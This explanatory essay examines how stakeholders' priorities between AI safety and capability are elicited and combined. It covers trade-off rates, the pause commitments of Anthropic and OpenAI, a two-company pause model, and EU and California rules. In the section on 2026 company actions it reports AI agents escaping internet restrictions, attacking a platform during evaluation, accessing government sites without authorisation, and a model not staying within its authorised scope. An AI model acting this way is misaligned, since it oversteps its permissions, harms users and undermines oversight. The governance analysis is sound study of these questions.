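# How Stakeholders' Priorities Between AI Safety and Capability Are Elicited and Combined When the Trade-off Is Vague

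## What is being traded, and what makes the trade-off vague

The trade-off between AI safety and capability is about how much speed, usefulness or commercial lead a developer or a society should give up to lower the risk of harm from AI systems. Stakeholders include the companies that build these systems, regulators, outside experts and the public. Most of them readily state a priority, but far fewer can quantify it, for instance by naming the longest delay they would accept for a given reduction in risk.

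Elicitation is any structured way of finding out people's priorities, such as a poll, a ranking task or an interview. Aggregation combines the priorities of several people or groups into one ranking, threshold or decision. Both are harder when the priority itself is vague, as two company decisions from late 2026 illustrate. In September, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, paused training and evaluation of its most capable models "at a real competitive cost", according to the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. In November, Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, delayed training its next model by at least six weeks on safety grounds, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Neither account gives a figure for how much risk the lost time would remove.

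### What the two words stand for

People who argue for safety may want a lower chance of a particular harm, tested safeguards, or an assurance that humans can still stop and correct the system. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), names loss of control, misuse for cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and economic disruption. OpenAI puts human control first. It proposes limits on how far superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability, may surpass people, even if developers align it perfectly with human aims. These safety goals can conflict. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) surveys research on such conflicts, including a finding that attackers can exploit the methods developers use to align language models.

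"Capability" can also mean several things: what a model can do, how soon the next one arrives, the cures and economic growth that might follow, or a company's position against its rivals. ABC News reports that Amodei calls a six-week delay "substantial" because of this rivalry, since American developers are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. A voter may care a great deal about cures but not at all about Anthropic's lead over OpenAI.

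Safety and capability do not always conflict. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), a paper on the race towards artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most tasks), distinguishes the safety range, which is the level of capability a developer can handle safely, from the capability frontier, which is the level it has reached. Deployment is safe if and only if the range lies above the frontier. Safety research raises the range, other AI research raises the frontier, and both can rise together. Competition creates the conflict by drawing labour away from safety work. It also shortens the useful life of each generation of models, so if progress is twice as fast, safety researchers have half as long to work with each generation before the next one replaces it.

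Test scores fit this picture fairly well. *R²AI* (2025) reports that leading models scored markedly higher on capability than on safety, and endorses Shanghai AI Lab's proposed "AI-45° Law", under which the two should rise in step. They did not rise in step on *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), a benchmark of how well models apply abstract human rights to people's actual lives. From Claude Sonnet 4.6 to Claude Opus 4.8, capability rose by 0.71 points and the harm score, where higher means safer, fell by 0.09. From Gemini 3 Flash to Gemini 3.1 Pro, capability rose by 0.61 and the harm score by 0.11. This is only one benchmark and two model families, but safety barely changed in either family, so the scores show no sign that it was sacrificed for capability. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of failures in AI agents, also finds that the two are only partly correlated, and that training aimed at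 safe behaviour reduced vulnerability by substantially more than general scaling would predict. If safety depends mostly on work aimed directly at it, then developers mainly give up engineers, computing power and time to improve it.

A survey question that asks people to choose between safety and capability presupposes a conflict, so a respondent who expects better safety research to deliver both cannot answer honestly. It would be better to name the scarce resource, such as time or a lead over a rival. The industry insiders interviewed in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) thought that the race for AI supremacy may be impossible to reconcile with safety. If they are right, the conflict comes largely from the race, and if rivals slowed down together, each would give up less by being cautious. OpenAI asks for shared standards for much the same reason.

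### Rates, weights and a sentence that settles little

Decision analysts, who build formal models of choices with several objectives, define trade-offs precisely. In *Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs*, Keeney (2002) defines a value trade-off as how much a person must gain on one objective to make up for a loss on another. The trade-off rate is how much of one good a person would give up for one more unit of another, such as the months of delay they would accept for each percentage point of risk removed.

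A numerical statement gives the rate at which someone would trade capability for safety, while an ordinal statement only ranks the two. "Safety matters more than capability" is ordinal, so people with very different views can endorse it. Suppose one regulator would accept at most two months of delay to remove a percentage point of catastrophic risk, and another would accept up to five years. Both can sincerely agree that safety matters more, but they would vote on opposite sides of a measure that removes one point and causes a one-year delay.

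The sentence is also silent on range, meaning how much safety and how much capability are at issue. Analysts usually write the value of an option *a* as a weighted sum:

v(a) = k_R · v_R(a) + k_D · v_D(a)

Here v_R scores the option on risk and v_D scores it on delay. Each score runs from 0 for the worst outcome among the options to 1 for the best. The weights k_R and k_D add up to 1, and they measure how much a change from worst to best on one criterion matters relative to a change from worst to best on the other.

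A person might accept up to nine months of delay for each percentage point of risk removed. If the options differ by up to 24 months of delay and up to 4 points of risk, the full range of risk is worth 4 × 9 = 36 months to her and the full range of delay is worth 24, so her weight on risk is 36/60, or 0.6. If the options differ by only 1 point of risk and the range of delay stays the same, the range of risk is worth 9 months and her weight on risk drops to 9/33, or about 0.27. The weight drops because the options differ less in risk, even though she still trades delay for risk at the same rate.

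People tend not to make this adjustment when a researcher asks them directly how important each criterion is. *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* describes two experiments on three ways of obtaining weights. Weights from direct questions about importance did not change with the range of outcomes, although the theory requires them to. So if a respondent rates safety at nine out of ten, nobody can convert that rating into months or percentage points.

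The remaining source of vagueness is how much people would give up to reduce a risk. Few people would trade at the same rate at every level of risk. Someone may accept nine months of delay to lower a risk from 5% to 4% but refuse three months to lower it from 1% to zero, while others would do the reverse.

### Three sources of vagueness

A person who cannot say how much capability they would give up for a given gain in safety may lack facts, may be using terms that have no agreed meaning, or may have no settled preference. Each problem needs a different solution.

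Amodei's September essay illustrates the lack of facts. He argues that if slowing down gave developers an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability, and they used it to advance alignment, they could "greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong". He gives a rough size for the delay but none for the reduction in risk, so someone who would accept nine months of delay per percentage point of risk removed cannot tell whether to agree. A one-year delay that halves a risk of 10% takes 2.4 months per point, well within that limit, but one that halves a risk of 1% takes 24 months per point, far beyond it. Better estimates would settle the question for this person, but they are hard to get. Experts consulted for *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) generally agreed that reliable methods for estimating AI risk are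 lacking.

People can also agree on a sentence but disagree about the decision when its key words have no settled meaning. *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz, 2020) describes a dispute over Rekognition, Amazon's face recognition service. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) used the service to compare public arrest photographs with pictures of members of Congress. It reported false matches, 40% of them people of colour, and concluded that the system was unsafe for uses such as law enforcement. Amazon replied that the ACLU had set the confidence threshold lower than Amazon recommended for a high-risk task. On Dobbe and colleagues' reading, both sides valued protection, but the ACLU meant protecting vulnerable communities from harm, while Amazon meant a system that works as its developers and customers had agreed. A poll in which both sides ranked safety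 first would not have shown this disagreement.

"Slower" is no clearer than "safe". Amodei wrote in September that pacing does not mean halting model training, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" but wants to "slow down enough". In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz first asks what pacing the frontier means, and presses Amodei to say whether he would want an indefinite pause if every relevant party joined it. A respondent who favours slower AI may mean a six-week delay or a worldwide stop, so the question writer should specify the measure.

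Such repairs don't work for someone who has no settled rate. Suppose a board member must choose between releasing a model now and releasing it after six months of work that removes one percentage point of risk. She accepts these figures and prefers neither option. She might be indifferent, in which case she should choose to wait if the delay is shortened to five months. If she still prefers neither, she was not indifferent, and her preferences are incomplete, meaning that for some pairs of options she neither prefers one nor is indifferent. Few questionnaires could detect this, since she would tick the same midpoint as an indifferent respondent.

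The philosopher Ruth Chang uses the word parity for options that can be compared even though neither is better and they are not equally good. Parity describes the options themselves, unlike incompleteness, which describes a person's preferences. Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021), in a later paper also called *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, extend the idea from one chooser to many stakeholders and argue that mathematical formalism alone cannot resolve such cases. Epistemicists hold instead that every pair of values has a ranking and the board member has merely failed to find it. If they are right, patient questioning could uncover her rate, but on Chang's account the same questioning may lead her to form one, and a different interviewer might lead her to a different rate.

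### Statements, conduct and thresholds

OpenAI states that it would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gives up human control over the future. This ranks two extremes but leaves open how long a delay OpenAI would accept to reduce the chance of losing control from 2% to 1%.

Revealed preference is what choices show when something is at stake, which makes it look like stronger evidence. Anthropic's delay does suggest that the company thought the extra safety was worth at least six weeks. But the delay doesn't show the rate at which Anthropic would trade capability for safety, because nobody has measured how much safety the six weeks added, and even what Anthropic gave up is uncertain. According to ABC News, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier.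 On that estimate, a six-week delay in late 2026 meant giving up roughly as much progress as a twelve-week delay in 2025. Anthropic's shares also closed 15.9% higher on the day of the announcement. They may have risen for other reasons, but the delay was not clearly a loss to the company's owners.

Many institutions express their priorities through thresholds instead. Schuett and colleagues define a threshold as a predefined point above which additional mitigations (measures to reduce risk) become necessary. The table uses their definitions, but the examples are invented.

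| Kind of threshold | What defines it | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Risk threshold | Probability and severity of harm | At most a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of an incident that kills 1,000 people |
| Capability threshold | Model abilities together with adequate safeguards | A model that can guide a novice in making a pathogen needs tested filters before release |
| Training compute threshold | Computing resources that went into training | Developers notify the regulator above a set number of operations |
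| Red line | Abilities that are unacceptable whatever the safeguards | No developer may build a model that can copy itself to outside servers |

Schuett and colleagues note that neither "capability threshold" nor "red line" has a universally accepted definition. Some practitioners use "capability threshold" as in the table, to mean a pairing of abilities with safeguards. A reader could also take it to mean the abilities alone, in which case safeguards would be the response to crossing it.

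A regulator who sets a risk threshold does not have to state a trade-off rate between safety and capability, but still has to weigh the two when choosing the threshold. Lowering it from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 would probably mean longer delays, and somebody has to judge whether the lower risk is worth them. Applied strictly, the threshold lets a developer add risk freely up to that limit, and no amount of usefulness exempts a system that exceeds it.

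### Three tests for the evidence

Whether a governance decision can rest on a company policy, an expert panel or a poll depends on three questions.

1. Does it measure a trade-off, or only importance? To measure a trade-off, people must see how much of one good they would lose and how much of the other they would gain, and the amounts must vary enough to show where they change their minds.

2. Can anyone combine the answers? Ratings of importance may rest on different ranges in different heads. Rates at least share a unit, though the average can mislead: the two regulators who would accept two months and five years average out at 31 months, a figure that neither of them holds. Someone with an incomplete preference may have no number to contribute at all.

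3. Would people give the same answers if someone asked them again? Response stability is how often the same person gives the same answer to the same question on different occasions. A respondent who has learned new facts in between may have good reason to change. If nothing has changed and the answer still moves, the first one was a poor basis for a rule meant to last for years.

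## How AI companies state the conditions for slowing down

Several large AI developers publish safety policies that say when they would delay, restrict or stop work on a model. The companies write these policies themselves and can revise them. They rarely discuss a trade-off openly, but the conditions under which they promise to stop reveal something about what they would give up for safety. Anthropic and OpenAI have both made some of their conditions depend on what rivals do.

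### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It matched levels of model ability with sets of safeguards, which it called AI Safety Levels. Anthropic said, as quoted by PC Gamer, that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the models outgrow the company's safety procedures. The second version, from October 2024, kept the commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards.

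As a statement of priority, this commitment put safety first almost regardless of what Anthropic would lose by pausing. Anthropic set no limit on how long a pause could last, and it now describes the old commitment as one that held whether or not other developers did the same. But it always reserved the right to revise the policy, including in response to rivals with weaker commitments, so the promise was less firm than it sounded.

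Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, is a complete rewrite. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what other companies do from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the recommendations unilaterally. The plans and recommendations can differ greatly. For models that could help an expert-backed team make a weapon far deadlier than COVID-19, Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument that such teams would not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. That would probably require security near the fourth of five levels that the research institute RAND defines for protecting models from theft. Anthropic's own plan is to extend its existing protections to more kinds of misuse and share what it learns about the threats with policymakers.

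The remaining promises to delay are in an appendix on competitors. They concern "highly capable" models, which in version 3.0 meant models that could fit two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one year.

| Situation | What Anthropic commits to |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, with clear evidence that no competitor is close | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
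| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument | Delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | A significant effort to match it, but not necessarily a delay |
| A close race in which at least one competitor is careless | No commitment to delay |

Anthropic lists the first three situations. The fourth is what they leave out, and it is arguably the closest to the market of 2026.

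Anthropic promises to delay "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". Anthropic itself judges whether its lead is significant, and it doesn't say how many months would count. The clause also limits the delay, because the promise ends once Anthropic believes its lead is no longer significant. If the lead were six months and anything under two months counted as insignificant, the promise would cover about four months of delay, however dangerous the model. Amodei says American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

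Anthropic has revised the policy several times since. According to its policy page (Anthropic, 2026), version 3.1 clarified that the company remains free to pause whenever it sees fit. In version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from July, Anthropic writes that it would "strongly consider pausing" even in situations outside the appendix. This signals an attitude but does not commit the company to pausing. A less visible change in version 3.4 may matter more. Anthropic now specifies that its threshold for automated research would not be crossed if AI tools greatly sped up research but other factors slowed it down, so that overall progress stayed constant. A model counts as highly capable only if it crosses that threshold, so the change rules out one reading under which the promises to delay would have applied sooner.

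Amodei has also stated a condition that does not depend on rivals. He believes it is possible to build AI safely and writes that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". Mowshowitz objects that Amodei doesn't explain how he would find out he was wrong. Without a test that others could apply, nobody outside Anthropic can tell how close the company is to stopping.

### Anthropic's reasons and its critics

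Anthropic's main reason for rewriting its policy is a collective action problem. The risk to society depends on what all developers do. If one paused while others continued with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic concedes that this had not yet happened as of February 2026, but it changed the policy because it thought such a situation likely enough to prepare for.

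GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes another reason, which is that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive to misjudge its own models, because declaring that a model had crossed a threshold would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause. These judgements were already difficult. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that ruling this out required more subjective assessments than it would like. That doesn't show that Anthropic was wrong, but it had a great deal at stake in a close decision about its own model.

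In place of the pause, Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. In each report, it must explain whether the benefits of its models justify their risks. Anthropic may sometimes argue that its models add little to the danger because other developers create much of it anyway. If that argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the report must be approved by both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company's public mission. A trade-off rate would most naturally appear in these reports, but the policy does not require Anthropic to put risks and benefits in a common unit. Anthropic can therefore conclude that the benefits are large enough without stating how large they had to be.

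Critics see the rewrite as part of a pattern. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reproduces a list in which Nathan Calvin, who campaigns for AI regulation, puts the loss of the unilateral commitment alongside Anthropic's deals for $500 billion of computing power and its heavy spending on speeding up AI research. Amodei answered with a list of sacrifices Anthropic had made, such as strict filters on biological questions, support for export controls and the delayed release of a model called Mythos. Mowshowitz accepts that these were large sacrifices, though he thinks other considerations forced several of them. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks, condemned the company in November for racing towards AI that can build itself. Anthropic announced at about the same time that it had activated part of its policy, according to a Financial Times report summarised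 in Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026).

The disagreement is largely about whether Anthropic is responding to a race or helping to cause it. The collective action argument depends on the assumption that Anthropic doesn't affect how fast its competitors move. But Amodei admits that being ahead "also accelerates the field", and if rivals are hurrying partly to catch Anthropic, a pause by Anthropic would also reduce the pressure on them. I expect it would relieve some of that pressure, but not all of it, since OpenAI and Chinese developers have other reasons to hurry.

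### OpenAI's clause about rivals

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sorts dangerous capabilities into levels. According to The Decoder, OpenAI must secure a system with High capability before deploying it, while a system with Critical capability also needs safeguards during development. Internal safety advisers make recommendations, but management decides.

In April 2025, OpenAI updated the framework to say that it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards". OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risk landscape had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and determine that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reports that critics of the update singled out this clause.

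OpenAI's clause is easier to check than Anthropic's, because a rival's release and OpenAI's acknowledgement are both public, whereas only Anthropic knows whether it still believes it has a significant lead. But OpenAI's condition about overall risk is weaker than it looks, because it restrains OpenAI less the more reckless a rival has been. If a rival had already released a model that helps anyone attack a power grid, OpenAI could remove many of its own filters without adding much to the total danger, since attackers would already have an alternative.

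Both companies also keep separate documents for their legal duties. OpenAI says its Frontier Governance Framework explains how its practices meet legal requirements, and that its Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond those requirements. A regulator who wanted to enforce a promise to slow down would have to check which document contains the promise.

### How a fixed priority can look like a change of values

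A small example shows how a company could abandon an unconditional pause without caring any less about safety. Suppose that companies A and B can each pause for six months or continue. A company that pauses alone falls six months behind the other, but if both pause, neither loses ground. Catastrophic risk falls by four percentage points if both pause and by only one point if one does. Company A would give up three months of its competitive position for each point of risk removed. Measured in months, and compared with both companies continuing, A's payoffs are:

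| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 4 × 3 = 12 | 1 × 3 − 6 = −3 |
| **A continues** | 1 × 3 + 6 = 9 | 0 |

A does better by pausing if B pauses (12 rather than 9) and by continuing if B continues (0 rather than −3). If A pauses one year and continues the next, the reason can be that B's behaviour changed, while A's trade-off rate stayed at three months per point. An observer might mistake the switch for a sign that A had stopped caring about safety.

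The same example shows how much a company's choices could reveal about its rate, *r*. If B pauses, A should pause only if 4*r* > *r* + 6, which simplifies to *r* > 2. If B continues, A should pause only if *r* > 6. A company with a rate below 2 therefore never pauses, one with a rate between 2 and 6 pauses only if its rival does, and one with a rate above 6 always pauses.

Anthropic's old policy fits a company with a rate above 6, while version 3.0 fits one with a rate between 2 and 6. Anthropic's rate could have fallen. Or its rate could always have been moderate, but in 2023 it expected rivals to follow its example and by 2026 it no longer did. The second explanation fits Amodei's theory of a "Race to the Top", in which responsible practices spread because customers and talented recruits reward them. The policies are consistent with both explanations.

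Every company with a rate above zero also prefers a joint pause to a joint race. A company with a rate of 1 would get 4 from a joint pause and 0 from a joint race, so it could sincerely call for everyone to slow down. But it would get 7 by continuing while its rival paused, so it would break the agreement if it could. A public call for a coordinated slowdown is therefore very weak evidence of how much a company would sacrifice for safety.

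Anthropic claims that a lone pause could leave the world less safe, which is a stronger claim than the example assumes. If pausing alone raised risk by one point, A's payoff would be −3 − 6 = −9, and a higher rate would make it worse. Even a company that cared only about safety would continue. The decision to race would then reveal no trade-off, and Anthropic and its critics would be disagreeing about how a lone pause affects total risk. A regulator could investigate that question without asking anyone about their values.

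Conditional promises also require each company to know what the others are doing. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether one of its scenarios applies. If one company is unsure what another is doing, it may race even though both would prefer to pause.

### Calls to slow down together

During 2026, the companies increasingly asked for rules that would bind everyone. In June, according to Fudan University, Anthropic proposed that leading laboratories coordinate to slow or pause the training of their most advanced models, with strict limitations. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff in September that he might coordinate a voluntary pause with rivals.

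Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposes three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators access similar to that of employees, democratic governments and industry would jointly govern the pace of AI, and the United States would seek to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls. Anthropic committed only to the first step, which slows a company down least. OpenAI made the same commitment. Mowshowitz reports that neither company has given evaluators the full access it promised, partly because both want to protect their intellectual property.

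Amodei's follow-up essay in November proposes a waiting period before developers use a new frontier model to help build later ones. This would limit recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of their own successors. He recommends that all developers wait 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic will wait only 14 days on its own, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. The joint wait is roughly four to six times as long. Because both figures come from the same person and concern the same measure, the difference is unusually direct evidence of how far a company's willingness to slow down depends on its rivals. Amodei calls the 14 days an experiment and says the period may grow, so it is not necessarily the longest wait Anthropic would accept.

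Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, a research group that studies AI timelines, to estimate how much these waits would delay superintelligence. A 60-day wait delayed it by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37. The effect is modest because researchers can keep working with the best AI model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the one being held back. These figures come from a single model of a process nobody has observed, but both are far short of the extra year or two Amodei hoped pacing would bring.

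Some critics think the proposed slowdown is far too small. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the plan to driving near a precipice in thick fog and slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that getting risk very low would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China. He would pause as soon as possible and then try to negotiate an international deal. If China seemed determined to race regardless, he would resume as slowly as possible without losing.

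Lifland's priority therefore also depends on competitors, but he disagrees with Amodei about who should move first. In the two-company example, A's best choice depends on what it expects B to do, so a visible pause by A could persuade B that pausing is safe. If it doesn't, A could lose six months. Lifland thinks the signal is worth that risk, while Amodei rejects a pause, partly because he fears that authoritarian states would develop powerful AI first.

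OpenAI's proposal for shared standards, published on the same day as Amodei's November essay, leaves open how anyone would enforce its limits, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). The company suggests basing the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. But its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also cannot verify OpenAI's published values, which come from its internal code. Companies that will slow down only when their rivals do therefore need a better way to check whether their rivals have slowed down.

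Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, implied in September that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, but said Meta had delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, 2026). So a company may delay one of its own models without wanting an industry-wide slowdown.

### What the companies did in 2026

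OpenAI slowed down several times in 2026. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, which it published on 18 August, gives two reasons: OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an evaluation, and early tests suggested that its forthcoming model Astra might reach the Critical level for cyberattacks. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

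A few days later OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra to selected customers. It reserved the full cyber capabilities for a small group of testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). OpenAI shelved the planned release of the model's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, after it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). A reader of the Preparedness Framework could have predicted some restriction on a Critical model, but not how long OpenAI would wait, or that it would sell a limited version of one model and withhold another.

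OpenAI's longer pause began in September. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, cite it as an example of having to take precautions without knowing whether other labs apply similar standards, according to Infobae's *OpenAI sobre la superinteligencia* (2026). If the pause really hurt the company, OpenAI was willing to slow down alone, which goes further than its clause about rivals suggests.

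The circumstances weaken that reading. Webtekno's *OpenAI, "Yapay Zekâyı Yavaşlatma" Çağrısında Anthropic'e Destek Verdi* reports that the pause followed a series of security breaches. In one, an agent got around its internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot service, which led to a leak of users' images. In others, agents gained unauthorised access to government websites. A company in that position might stop training to repair its systems and limit its legal exposure, even if it cared little about long-term risk. OpenAI was also short of computing power. Siddiqui reports that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan because of demand for Astra. Pausing training could free some computing power for paying customers, which would make the pause a smaller sacrifice than the lost research time suggests.

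Anthropic's delay in November is better evidence in one respect, because the company says no incident prompted it. Anthropic moved the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, from November to January. According to The Straits Times, it also postponed the full internal use of one frontier model, paused the general release of new ones, and used the time to find and fix over 18,000 security issues. The appendix on competitors probably didn't require any delay, since rivals were close behind, so Anthropic appears to have been more cautious than its written commitments required.

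Six weeks is about 1.5 months, but the trade-off rate this implies for Anthropic depends on the gain in safety, which has not been measured. If the work cut catastrophic risk by a full percentage point, Anthropic has shown only that it would give up at least 1.5 months per point. If it cut the risk by a tenth of a point, that minimum rises to 15 months per point. The number of security issues doesn't show which figure is right, since 18,000 trivial faults may matter less than one serious one.

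It is also difficult to confirm that the delay happened as described. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see training begin. Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in the prospectus for its stock market listing, which warned investors that safety measures could slow it down relative to competitors. The disclosure is more credible because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, and for this reason the post accepts that Anthropic did postpone something. But the company presented the delay to investors as a risk before the listing and to the public as safety leadership after it, so the public account may be partly publicity.

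The commercial cost is just as uncertain. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September and two more models on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading, so the delay did not interrupt its current sales. Its share price rose on the day Amodei published his essay, but the rise had at least one other possible cause. The index provider MSCI was adding the shares to its global indexes at that day's close, which required index funds to buy them.

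Older cases have similar gaps. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic held back the first Claude for roughly six months because it was unsure of the model's safety properties. He has also written that it held back Mythos from February to June 2026 and probably gave up much of a several-month lead. Both delays were longer than the one in November, and they suggest that Anthropic has sometimes made real sacrifices. But both accounts come from the company's chief executive after the fact, and Anthropic had no reason to publicise the times it decided not to wait.

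A regulator could learn much more from such decisions by changing what companies record. Whenever a developer considers a delay, even if it then rejects it, it could give an outside evaluator the planned date, its estimate of the current risk and the risk it expects to remain after the extra work. Accepted delays would put lower bounds on the developer's trade-off rate and rejected ones would put upper bounds on it, if the evaluator also recorded what rivals were doing at the time.

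## How laws and regulators define acceptable AI risk

The European Union and California already legally require large AI developers to manage severe risks, and New York will from January 2027. None of the three sets a probability of disaster above which a developer must stop. Nuclear and aviation regulators do set such limits, and researchers have proposed ways to set them for AI.

### The European Union

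The EU's AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The definition (reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*) covers risks that are specific to the most capable models, can spread at scale, and significantly affect the EU market through the models' reach or through foreseeable harm to health, safety, fundamental rights or society. It doesn't specify how likely or severe the harm must be. The Act does set one numerical threshold, under which a model trained with more than 10^25 operations counts as posing systemic risk. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, regard such thresholds as an initial filter for deciding which models need scrutiny, because computing power is a very imperfect proxy for risk.

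Developers can find more detail in the safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which they may sign voluntarily. A signatory promises to develop, sell or use a model only if it determines that the systemic risks are acceptable. It writes the criteria for that decision itself, but they must include:

- measurable tiers of risk, defined at least partly by what the model can do, with at least one tier that the model has not yet reached
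- an explanation of how the company uses these tiers to judge each risk and the overall risk, and why this keeps them acceptable
- a safety margin for errors, such as tests that miss an ability or safeguards that attackers get around.

The Code allows an exception to its requirement for tiers only for risks outside its specified list. Signatories must also estimate each risk's probability and severity, although a word such as "moderate" or "critical" is enough.

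These rules leave developers a lot of room to decide how much risk is acceptable. Suppose one developer will release a model only if it helps a novice make a pathogen no more than a textbook would, while another will release a model that helps far more, as long as its filters block 99% of dangerous requests. Both could define measurable tiers, add a margin, and call the remaining risk acceptable. The amounts of risk they accept might differ by a factor of a hundred, and the required criteria would not reveal the difference.

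The Code is firmer than the companies' own policies in one respect, because its rule against proceeding with unacceptable risks has no exception for a developer whose rivals are careless. OpenAI's framework allows the company to adjust its requirements in that situation. A signatory to the Code could try to include its rivals' behaviour in its criteria, but it would have to justify this to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

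Before releasing a model, a signatory must send the AI Office a report that explains why the risks are acceptable, how it decided to proceed, and under what foreseeable conditions its justification would no longer hold. The last item could reveal something about the trade-off, because the company must say what would change its mind. But the company does not have to estimate what it would have lost by delaying the release or how much the delay would have reduced the risk.

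The developer proposes what risk is acceptable and the Commission can reject that judgement, but neither has a published number to refer to. Signing the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance, and under *Article 55* a provider that follows neither the Code nor a European standard must show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the duties began in August 2025, and since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, obtain access to models and order recalls.

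### California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It succeeded a stricter bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, as the law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) recounts. The full text, available in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), puts a number on the harm but not on its probability. A "catastrophic risk" is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of three things:

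- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- a cyberattack, or conduct that would be a crime such as murder or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- a model that evades the control of its developer or user.

The law does not define "material", so one company might apply it to a 1 in 1,000 chance per year, while another might apply it only from 1 in 100. The law also excludes harm from information that people could easily find elsewhere.

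SB 53 requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish and comply with their own framework for setting thresholds, applying safeguards and reviewing both before a release. It does not prohibit a developer from creating an unreasonable risk or releasing a model that poses a catastrophic one. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, which is less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of any developer above the $500 million threshold.

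A company therefore takes on more legal risk by making a precise promise than a vague one. If its framework sets a limit of 1 in 10,000 and its own estimate is higher, releasing the model could be a violation. If the framework refers only to "appropriate" safeguards, a violation is much harder to prove. Companies can also relax their frameworks if they publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

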